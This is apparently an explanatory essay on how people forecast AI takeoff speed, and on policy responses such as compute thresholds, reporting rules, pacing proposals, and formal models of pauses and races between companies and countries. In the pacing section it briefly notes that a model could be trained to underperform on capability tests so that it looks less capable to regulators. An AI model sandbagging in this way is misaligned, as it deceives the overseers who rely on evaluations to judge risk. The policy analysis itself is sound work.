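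A year earlier, forecasters had somewhat overestimated AI's benchmark performance. In a survey of predictions for 2025, respondents expected AI to score 88% on SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing real software bugs, and it scored 81%. They also underestimated the revenue of the leading AI companies by a factor of about two. A forecaster who graded her own entries on Planned Obsolescence found that she too had been somewhat too optimistic about benchmarks and much too pessimistic about revenue. In 2026, the capability forecasts turned out too low. *I underestimated AI capabilities again*, by a member of METR's staff, describes forecasts for software engineering that seemed much too conservative within about a month.

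So far, people have both overestimated and underestimated near-term capabilities by moderate amounts, and have found out quickly. This gives them a modest track record, while takeoff forecasters have none.

### When the ruler is too short

A precise question can also become unanswerable when the test it relies on can't reliably measure newer models. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* (2026) gives Mythos a 50% horizon of at least 16 hours, and METR considers any figure above 16 hours unreliable with its current tasks.

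Suppose a test includes only five tasks that take experts longer than 16 hours, and a model completes four. A different result on just one task would change its success rate on them from 80% to either 60% or 100%. The curve must fall to 50% at some longer task length, but whether that is 30 hours or 300 depends on a few results. METR could add longer tasks, but someone has to work out how long each takes a person, and timing an expert on a month-long task is expensive.

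One of the researchers whom Field and colleagues interviewed said that if the trend holds, "you can put it on a calendar", and guessed that a 40-hour horizon was about five doublings away. At seven months each, that is 35 months from August 2025, or the middle of 2028. Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* puts the doubling time during 2025 at roughly 3.5 months, which would bring the date forward to early 2027. These forecasts are specific and far enough apart to test, but with its current tasks METR couldn't confirm a 40-hour horizon even if AI reached one on schedule.

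The 80% version stays usable for longer, because a model reaches a given length at 80% reliability later than at 50%, but it eventually has the same problem. If the ratio between the two horizons stayed as it was for Mythos, a model with an 80% horizon of eight hours would have a 50% horizon of at least 41 hours. That model would succeed at nearly everything METR could give it, leaving few failures for fitting the curve.

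Other tests have become less useful in the same way. MMLU, an exam covering 57 subjects, was supposed to stay hard for years. Sarma and colleagues report that the best score was about 44% in 2020, and that by 2024 several models scored over 86%, close to the human expert level of 90%. After that, the leading models were only a few points apart, so the exam was little help in telling which was better.

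Replacing an outdated test can change forecasts by itself. In the AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), Daniel Kokotajlo moved his median date for an automated coder from late 2029 to mid-2028, partly because of new models and partly because the group had switched to a newer version of METR's measure. A forecasting question should therefore name the version of the test and specify how the question will be resolved if nobody can run that test any more.

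### Grading AI 2027

The most detailed attempt to check a takeoff forecast concerns *AI 2027*, a scenario that Kokotajlo, Eli Lifland and others published in April 2025. In it, a fictional company fully automates coding and then builds a superintelligence, both in 2027. Lifland acknowledges in AXRP's *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026) that vague claims are more likely to be true, but thinks working out specific hypotheses is valuable even if each one is unlikely. Because the scenario is detailed, the team could also grade its predictions.

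In early 2026 the team compared the predictions for 2025 with what had happened, in the AI Futures Project's *Grading AI 2027’s 2025 Predictions* (2026). For each numerical prediction, they estimated how fast the world was moving relative to the scenario, where 1 means exactly on pace. The overall result was about 0.65. Most of the qualitative predictions were on pace, such as the early popularity of coding agents. Some of the specific results were:

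| Prediction | Outcome |
|---|---|
| 85% on SWE-bench Verified by mid-2025, up from 72% | The best score was 74.5% |
| Annual revenue of $18 billion for the leading company | OpenAI reached about $20 billion |
| A valuation of $500 billion in June 2025 | OpenAI had reached it by October |
| A lead of three to nine months over competitors | The leading American companies were within about two months of one another |

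The 65% figure depends on how the results are averaged. The team averaged them within categories first, so that the seven predictions about computing power, out of 15, wouldn't dominate. If every prediction counts equally, the mean is 75% and the median 84%. The team had a sensible reason for its choice, but it was grading its own work.

The baselines for two of the measures also changed. METR's time horizon grew at 1.04 times the pace of the team's central model, but only 0.66 times the pace in a graph the team had published with an error. The estimate of how much AI speeds up research scored very low, which one of the graders, in a reply on Second Thoughts, attributes mostly to the team changing its mind about the level of the speed-up rather than its growth rate.

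None of these grades cover the takeoff, which hasn't happened. The team calculated that if progress continued at 65% of the predicted pace, takeoff would run from late 2027 to mid-2029. Dividing the scenario's durations by 0.65 reproduces these dates. The 21 months or so from publication to the start of 2027 become about 32, which puts the start of takeoff in late 2027. The 12-month takeoff becomes about 18 months long, which puts its end in mid-2029.

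The evidence gives some support for the delayed start, since AI must get better at coding before it can automate coding, but almost none for the longer takeoff. The 2025 results don't show how fast AI will improve once it does all of a company's coding, yet the calculation applies the same factor to both periods. The team then adjusted for slower expected growth in computing power and staff, which moved the takeoff to between mid-2028 and mid-2030.

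When Kokotajlo and Lifland graded the scenario, Kokotajlo's median for the length of the takeoff was about one year and Lifland's was about two. The grade showed that the team's intermediate predictions for 2025 were somewhat too aggressive but roughly in the right direction, which is a reason to take its next predictions seriously. But the grade is equally compatible with both medians, so it can't show which of the two men is right about takeoff speed.

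### Forecasting the time between two milestones

Forecasting platforms score predictions on questions that anyone can post, but each question needs criteria that someone can check. Sarma and colleagues suspect that this makes the platforms' AGI dates too early. A checkable target is usually narrower than what people mean by AGI, and therefore easier to reach. On prediction markets, a bet about the 2040s also ties up the bettor's money for decades.

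In July 2026 the forecasting site Metaculus listed August 2028 as the forecast for "weakly general AI" and October 2032 for the "first general AI system". The gap between these dates is about four years, but it can be very different from the gap forecasters expect between the two events, as an invented example with three equally likely futures shows.

| Future | Weaker AI arrives | Stronger AI arrives | Time between them |
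|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2027 | 2028 | 1 year |
| B | 2028 | 2040 | 12 years |
| C | 2036 | 2037 | 1 year |

The median dates are 2028 for the weaker system and 2037 for the stronger one, nine years apart, but the median time between them is one year. A forecaster who thinks a quick transition is likely, but is unsure when it will begin, could give these dates. Finding out what she thinks about takeoff requires asking her about the interval directly and specifying how to count cases in which the stronger system never arrives.

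Even a well-written question about the interval can't resolve until some time after the first milestone. Until then, nobody can tell good forecasters from bad ones, and those who did well on other questions may not do well on this one. Sarma and colleagues cite an analysis of 95 predictions about when advanced AI would arrive, which found that experts' predictions resembled both non-experts' predictions and past predictions that had failed. They also cite a tournament in which superforecasters and subject experts still disagreed substantially about the risks of AI after months of structured discussion.

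### From a capability to a takeoff

Some forecasters try to connect the two kinds of question. Anthropic predicted that "powerful AI" would emerge in late 2026 or early 2027. Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?* defines the prediction precisely enough that it could be proved wrong, works out what progress would have to look like along the way, and gives it about a 6% chance of coming true. It also criticizes Anthropic for not making intermediate predictions, which would have let people judge the forecast before the deadline.

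Intermediate results help only if people agree on what they imply, though. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* found that people who expected human-level AI before 2030 tended to predict higher benchmark scores for 2025. But it also notes that someone could predict the same scores and still expect human-level AI much later because she thinks benchmarks measure the wrong things. High scores would then give her no reason to expect it sooner.

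One remedy is to ask forecasters about that step directly. For *Forecasting the Impacts of AI R&D Acceleration* (2025), METR and the Forecasting Research Institute surveyed eight experts in AI forecasting and ten superforecasters about the consequences of faster AI research, partly to find out where they disagreed most. The institute later put related questions to its much larger panel. Its *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* describes a round on whether AI-driven research would lead to an explosion of capabilities, with questions about observable outcomes such as technology companies' valuations and hiring.

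A conditional question can be as precise as a capability forecast. One could ask, "If AI completes eight-hour software tasks 80% of the time by the end of 2027, will the best model's horizon double within the following three months?" Forecasters would know within a few years whether they were right, provided the test still worked. Their results on a series of such questions would gradually show which of them understand the feedback loop, long before anyone could time a complete takeoff.

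For now, capability forecasts can predict what AI will do over the next year or two, as long as the test still allows scores higher than the best model's. They can't show whether progress will speed up once AI does most of the research. Takeoff forecasts address that question, and only they estimate how much time people might have afterwards, but nobody has yet been able to check one against what happened. A planner choosing between estimates of a one-year and a two-year takeoff has to examine the assumptions behind each, because neither forecaster's past accuracy can show which estimate is better.

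## What can policymakers do with each description?

Governments have to write rules before anyone knows whether a takeoff would last one year or two. The two descriptions help with different parts of that job. Capabilities give officials something to test for, so a law can specify which models it covers and what their developers must do. Estimates of speed show how early those duties have to begin. Unlike a list of capabilities, they also raise the question of whether governments should limit the pace of development.

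### What the laws cover

The main laws on advanced AI use training compute as an initial threshold, and a company can calculate that figure before anyone has tested the model. The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations. California's SB 53 covers developers that have trained a model with more than 10²⁶ operations, and reserves its heavier duties for those with annual revenue above $500 million. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, largely follows California's law.

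Capabilities matter at the next step. The EU's code of practice, which companies can follow to show that they comply with the Act, singles out four dangers: weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks, loss of control and harmful manipulation. California's SB 53 concerns incidents that kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or do more than $1 billion in damage, for instance because a model gave expert-level help with a biological weapon. Large developers must publish the thresholds they use to judge whether a model could cause such an incident, but they choose those thresholds themselves, so in practice the law relies on company levels such as OpenAI's High and Critical.

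None of these rules limits how fast capabilities may grow. The EU code comes closest, since companies that follow it estimate when they will have a model that passes the highest risk level their existing models have reached. That is a forecast of the time between two capabilities, but even a forecast of one month would not by itself oblige a company to slow down.

The speed of progress still affects these laws, because it determines how quickly their compute thresholds go out of date. If better software keeps cutting the computing power needed for a given capability to about a third each year, a model that takes 10²⁶ operations to train today will take about 4 × 10²⁴ in three years. A model with the same abilities would then fall below both the Californian and European thresholds.

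A dangerous capability can also trigger a pause in research. *Coordinated Pausing* (2023) proposes a scheme in which a developer whose model fails a test for dangerous capabilities pauses some of its research and notifies the other developers, who pause related work too. They resume once they have adequate precautions. The scheme doesn't require a forecast of takeoff, but it depends on the test detecting dangerous capabilities in time.

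### Seeing inside the companies

GovAI argues that existing reporting rules either don't adequately cover the AI that companies use for their own research or don't specify which figures to report. SB 53 is an example of the second problem. It requires large developers to assess catastrophic risks from internal use and send summaries to the state, but not to report how much of their research is done by AI.

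GovAI wants companies to give governments and outside auditors three kinds of information. The first would show whether an intelligence explosion is likely, and includes how a company divides its research budget among people, chips for experiments and chips for running AI systems that do research. The second would help detect the start of an intelligence explosion, and includes the share of research contributions that come from AI and how fast algorithms are becoming more efficient. The third would cover how companies decide to give AI a larger role in research, who oversees it, and what has gone wrong.

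Governments could go further and put inspectors inside AI companies. GovAI compares this to American nuclear regulation, where inspectors work at the power stations, and to bank supervision. GovAI would apply the strictest rules to companies at the frontier of automated research or above some meaningful level of capability.

Reporting is useful whether or not officials expect an explosion. If AI speeds up research only slightly, they will see that in the figures and can drop plans they no longer need. But a government would gain little from collecting the figures without staff who understand them. IFP, an American think tank, also recommends transparency about automated research, and wants Congress to give the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the federal government's AI testing body, at least $84 million a year.

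GovAI's second priority is finding ways to constrain an explosion. Its options include conditions for continuing development, limits on how much capabilities may rise in a given period, and the power to pause particular research jobs in a data centre. It warns that a government could abuse these powers by slowing every company except a favoured one. It also suggests simulating an explosion in war games to reduce the risk of conflict between countries.

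The third priority is to prepare early, since normal policymaking would be too slow once an intelligence explosion had begun. Governments would fund medical countermeasures, find safe ways to use AI in their own work, and write emergency plans to put into effect as evidence emerged. But GovAI concedes that defining an intelligence explosion precisely remains "an area for future work", so officials may have to act without agreeing that one has started.

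### What would a limit on pace measure?

In July 2026, more than 1,000 employees of leading AI companies signed an open letter called "Pacing the Frontier". They asked the US government to support an international effort to build the tools needed to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development", but they did not ask for an immediate slowdown.

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, took up the phrase in his September essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*. According to the news agency ANI, he proposed outside evaluators working within the companies, coordination across the industry and cooperation between countries. Anthropic unilaterally committed to the evaluators, and OpenAI's Sam Altman promised to match that commitment.

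*How to pace the US frontier*, the AI Futures Project's response to the letter, defines pacing as moderating the time at which AI above a specified capability level appears in a given jurisdiction. This definition combines a capability with a date, so it needs both descriptions. The group proposes four rules, and each requires inspectors to establish something different.

| Rule | Example | What inspectors must establish | A way it could fail |
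|---|---|---|---|
| Pause | All computing power serves outside customers | That no chips train or improve models | Companies generate training data in advance |
| Minimum shares of computing power | 70% for customers, 25% for published safety research | What the chips are doing | Safety research also improves capabilities |
| Only older models for AI research | Models must have finished training nine months earlier | Whether a given use of AI counts as AI research | Companies exploit exemptions for testing or safety work |
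| Cap on risk | 1% existential risk a month | The probability of a catastrophe that has never happened | Companies press the assessors for low estimates |

The first three rules restrict what companies do, in the hope of slowing progress. To find out whether they work, a government would also have to measure capabilities, including those of unreleased models. The AI Futures Project suggests using something like the Epoch Capabilities Index, with some private tests to make cheating harder. A company might still train a model to do badly on the tests. Forethought's *How Can AI Labs Incorporate Risks From AI Accelerating AI Progress* measures pace by how quickly the computing power needed for training falls. If the requirement used to halve every 12 months and now halves every four months, software progress is three times as fast. But this measure wouldn't show how close a model was to any particular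 danger.

People who disagree about takeoff speed could accept the same rule about older models, because its effect depends on how fast AI improves. If AI improves slowly, a nine-month-old model is nearly as good as a new one, and researchers lose little by using it. If AI improves very quickly, the older model is much worse and the rule slows research a lot, but this is also when the rule is most needed.

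A monthly cap on risk is closest to what matters, but it doesn't limit the total risk. Suppose three companies each run a 1% risk every month. After 18 months, the combined risk is about 42%. If the cap stretches the takeoff to 30 months and each company still uses its full allowance, the combined risk is about 60%. To keep the total near 40%, a regulator would have to lower the cap to about 0.6% or make sure that companies stayed well below 1% for much of the time.

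Other proposals target the computing power that companies use for research. *How should you slow down AI progress if it becomes necessary*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, recommends a hard cap and a progressive tax, and argues that six-month pauses and bans on data centres would have serious drawbacks. *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*, published on Noahpinion in response to the July letter, would wait until automated research passed a threshold for severe risk and then give companies incentives to move resources elsewhere. It is cautious because it finds good evidence of rapid progress towards automated research but less evidence about how much this will speed up AI or endanger people.

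### Does more time make people safer?

Late in 2026 the economist Li Gan published several formal models of pacing. All of them use the same takeoff period, which begins when an AI can automate AI engineering and ends when one surpasses top human experts in every scientific field. In these models, takeoff at full speed lasts 18 months and carries a 75% chance of catastrophe.

AI covers the first half of the distance between the two levels in about 15 months and the second half in three. Gan also places three quarters of the danger in the second half.

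In *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (Gan, 2026), danger has two sources. State hazard comes from having a model of a given capability in the world, so it builds up with every month that the model exists. Step hazard comes from moving to a stronger model whose properties nobody yet knows. Safety research reduces both:

monthly hazard = (state hazard + step hazard × pace of progress) × e^(−S)

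S is the stock of safety knowledge. In the models' main scenario, a year of research at the usual level adds about 1.03 to S, which multiplies every later hazard by 0.36.

A pause therefore gives researchers time to learn, but it also adds months of exposure to the current model. A 75% chance of catastrophe corresponds to a total hazard of 1.39, because 1 − e^(−1.39) is about 0.75. If companies pause for 12 months at the start and then follow their old schedule, the hazard from that schedule falls from 1.39 to about 0.49, and the pause itself adds about 0.02. The total of 0.51 corresponds to a 40% chance of catastrophe.

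Citing this as evidence that a pause works would be a mistake. Gan took the 18 months, the 75% and the 40% from the AI Futures Project, which offered them "for the sake of example". Gan chose the productivity of safety research so that a 12-month pause would produce the 40%. In the original example, that figure was for a cap on risk, not a pause. Gan says that the numbers describe a scenario and are not estimates. The models are useful for showing how one assumption affects another, but they can't show how dangerous a takeoff would be.

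The same formulas show why the timing of a pause matters. Here is what they imply for a one-month pause during which safety research continues at its usual level.

| Pause begins | Hazard still ahead | Removed by a month of research | Added by a month of exposure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Month 0 | 1.39 | 0.11 | Less than 0.01 |
| Month 15 | 1.05 | 0.09 | 0.05 |
| Month 17 | 0.66 | 0.05 | 0.18 |

A pause is very worthwhile at the start of the takeoff, but at month 17 it does more harm than good. By then the current model is very dangerous to have around, and less of the takeoff remains for new knowledge to make safer.

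The AI Futures Project believes the opposite. It cares most about slowing down late, when AI would be smart enough to help with safety research, making each month more useful. The version of Gan's model behind the table assumes that research is equally productive throughout and leaves out any danger after the takeoff ends. Changing either assumption could make a late pause worthwhile. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* considers research that becomes more productive later, but notes that waiting for it leaves the earlier months unprotected.

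The crucial unknown is how productive safety research will be. Amodei thinks slower progress could give it an extra year or two, and that today's models have made it far more productive. Gan considers a government that promises both a ceiling on monthly risk and a delay of no more than 12 months. Without any safety knowledge, the final model would be about 57 times as dangerous as the ceiling allows, so researchers would have to halve the danger nearly six times. Even with every chip devoted to safety, that would take at least 17.2 of the 30 months available. If research were less than 57% as productive as assumed, no policy could keep both promises.

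### Racing, and the word "super intelligence"

A company that slows down alone may lose its lead. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) models three companies that compete for a commercial prize but share the risk of catastrophe. When they race, takeoff lasts 18 months. A shared rule, chosen to maximise what the companies jointly stand to gain, would lengthen it to 69 months and reduce the chance of catastrophe from 75% to about 6%.

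If only one company adopts the slower pace, the others slow down a little, and the risk falls only to 57%. If the risk at full speed is only 25%, the common rule lowers it to about 4%, a drop of 21 percentage points instead of 69. In both cases, the companies would have to nearly stop putting computing power into capability research, which is far stricter than what most people have in mind when they call for pacing.

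The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which six companies signed on 29 September 2026, contains no such rule. Gan summarises its four layers as internal controls, a team that checks them, an outside auditor or evaluator, and an independent board committee. The accord is voluntary, sets no penalties and doesn't address how fast companies develop AI. In the model, the accord can reduce risk by encouraging safety work, but companies respond by racing faster. If each company put 25% of its computing power into safety instead of 5%, the risk would fall from 75% to about 54%.

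The accord is named after superintelligence, the end point of a takeoff, but its commitments cover capabilities and alignment in areas such as cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical threats. None of the four layers, as Gan describes them, depends on whether a model is superintelligent. This makes the commitments easier to apply, because the companies can start auditing without agreeing on what superintelligence means. But the name doesn't indicate when stricter duties should begin.

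The same vagueness appears in diplomacy. Axios reported in September that the United States and China had agreed to a "Super Intelligence Dialogue", but China's own statement called it the "China-U.S. AI Dialogue", according to The Express Tribune. The difference hardly matters for their new AI incident channel, because either side can report a break-in without classifying the system responsible. But if a treaty banned superintelligence, each government could adopt a definition that exempted its own systems.

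An agreement to pause would also have to account for any growth in computing power during the pause. *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) assumes that one country starts six months behind the other and would initially need 12 months to catch up with a halted leader. Because computing power keeps growing, after two years a secret programme could catch up in less than six months, leaving the leader less time to detect the violation and respond. In the main example, both countries find cooperation worthwhile for about 19 months, or about 32 if monitoring costs half as much. The AI Futures Project's plan for an international agreement includes a five-year pause.

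*AI breakout time*, a post on LessWrong, argues that pausing at a higher capability threshold leaves less time to stop someone who breaks the rules. AI helps to build its successors, so going from 80% to 100% of the way to a dangerous capability should take less time than going from 60% to 80%. A higher threshold does let the world benefit from better AI before the pause. To choose a safe one, negotiators have to consider both the capability itself and how fast a violator could move beyond it.

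Domestic rules can have unwelcome effects abroad for similar reasons. In Gan's two-country model, a risk ceiling or a ban on using new models for research makes the leading country safer but raises worldwide risk if its rival keeps racing. Both rules slow the leader mainly towards the end of takeoff, when the rival can catch up at a high level of capability. Minimum shares of computing power spread the delay more evenly and avoid this problem in the model. The AI Futures Project lists this more even distribution as a weakness because it wants more of the extra time to come late.

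### Which part should be slower?

Takeoff terms have also shaped the strategy of AI companies. In *Planning for AGI and beyond* (2023), Sam Altman wrote that many people at OpenAI thought the safest combination was an early AGI followed by a gradual takeoff. *Short timelines and slow, continuous takeoff* (2023), a LessWrong post by people with no connection to OpenAI, tries to reconstruct the reasoning behind this view, though they were not fully persuaded by it.

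The argument for an early takeoff is that it might be more likely to be gradual, and a gradual takeoff is safer because people can adjust as AI improves. The leading laboratories in 2023 were few and all Western, and most took the risks seriously, so they had a better chance of agreeing to slow down than a larger, more varied group would have later. Starting early would also leave less time for a hardware overhang to build up and cause a sudden jump.

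Once takeoff begins, researchers can study powerful systems directly, and governments can see what they need to regulate. A month during takeoff could be worth several months before it, so it might make sense to accept AGI sooner in exchange for a longer takeoff.

One reader objected that a company can't choose a slow takeoff, because the speed depends mostly on the technology. A company has more control over when AGI arrives. If it hurries and takeoff is still fast, it has lost time before AGI without getting a slower takeoff in return. This is the argument's most serious weakness, since hurrying is fairly certain to bring AGI sooner but may not slow takeoff.

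The value of a pause also depends on how useful time during takeoff is compared with time before it. Another reader guessed that a pause might gain six months now and lose three later. On that guess, a pause is worthwhile only if a month during takeoff is worth less than two months before it. A third reader thought time during takeoff was ten times as valuable for safety research. If both guesses were right, the pause would lose more than it gained, but neither reader had measured these quantities.

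Calls for "slower" AI are of little use unless they specify which stage of development should take longer. Slowing down just before AI becomes dangerous could be far more valuable than slowing down years earlier. Suppose it takes 24 months to automate coding and another 12 to reach superintelligence. Adding six months to either stage would delay superintelligence to month 42, but only lengthening the second would give people more time to work with automated coders before superintelligence arrives.

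The OpenAI argument can support opposite policies at different times. In 2023 it seemed to favour going faster, on the assumption that takeoff had not begun. But if takeoff starts when AI contributes substantially to AI research, it may already be under way, in which case the same premise about the value of time now favours slowing down. A person could therefore consistently accept that premise in 2023 and sign the pacing letter in 2026.

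### When should officials act?

The AI Futures Project is confident that strong limits on the pace of AI progress should begin around the time AI can fully automate coding. Its members' median estimates for that milestone range from 2027 to 2030. They warn that by the time people agree AI has reached it, AI may have passed more dangerous milestones. Some of them would therefore begin strong limits today, and all of them would at least test moderate ones.

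Sarma and colleagues suggest different triggers for different policies. Safety rules should respond to a model's demonstrated capabilities, since a model that can help design a dangerous virus is a concern before anyone sells access to it. Help for displaced workers can wait for changes in employment and wages, although governments have to build the programmes in advance. Support for research should continue whatever the forecasts, so policymakers need a view on takeoff speed for only some of these policies.

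One proposed sign for officials to watch for is AI that substantially automates more than half of AI research. This is much more concrete than "the start of takeoff", but people could still disagree about whether it has happened. In August 2026 Anthropic's Claude led 26% of the company's AI research and development, and led or collaborated on more than 90%. Claude was about halfway to the threshold if "substantially automates" means leading the work, but well past it if close collaboration counts. Officials who want to use this sign should choose a definition before seeing the next figure.

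Sarma and colleagues don't want such signs to trigger an automatic response. They point out that policy didn't change dramatically when AI passed professional exams and tests that were expected to stay hard for years. In their view, people can't specify thresholds well in advance, and the right response depends on circumstances that nobody can foresee.

That is a reasonable warning about detailed responses, but a weaker argument against committing to anything. If officials must debate the meaning of every milestone after AI reaches it, companies and rival governments will have strong reasons to call the latest one unimportant. A modest automatic step, such as an outside review within two weeks, would avoid much of the delay from such debates without deciding the outcome beforehand.

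Alarms based on speed are harder to defend than alarms based on capability. If a model breaks into a hardened system, experts can repeat the test. If a company's research appears to have doubled in pace, sceptics can attribute the result to the choice of baseline, extra chips or the test itself, and the evidence that might resolve their doubts is often confidential. A government that ordered a costly slowdown on those grounds could struggle to justify it in court or to voters. Acting too early also does harm. Sarma and colleagues mention rules that favour large companies over small ones and restrictions that hold back defensive uses of AI.

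But waiting for a capability to appear can leave very little time to act. In Gan's scenario, AI is only about 29% of the way through takeoff after 12 months. An official who assumed steady progress would expect another 29 months, but only six remain. If reviews were annual, the one after month 12 would come at month 24, six months after the takeoff had ended. For this reason, Sarma and colleagues recommend much more frequent monitoring that uses several imperfect signs instead of a single decisive one.

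The more harm a policy would do if it were mistaken, the more evidence policymakers should have before adopting it. A suspected acceleration is enough to justify asking a company for its records or sending in an auditor, because those steps impose little burden and are easy to reverse. Stopping a training run requires stronger evidence, such as a demonstrated capability together with signs that the safeguards will not be ready in time.
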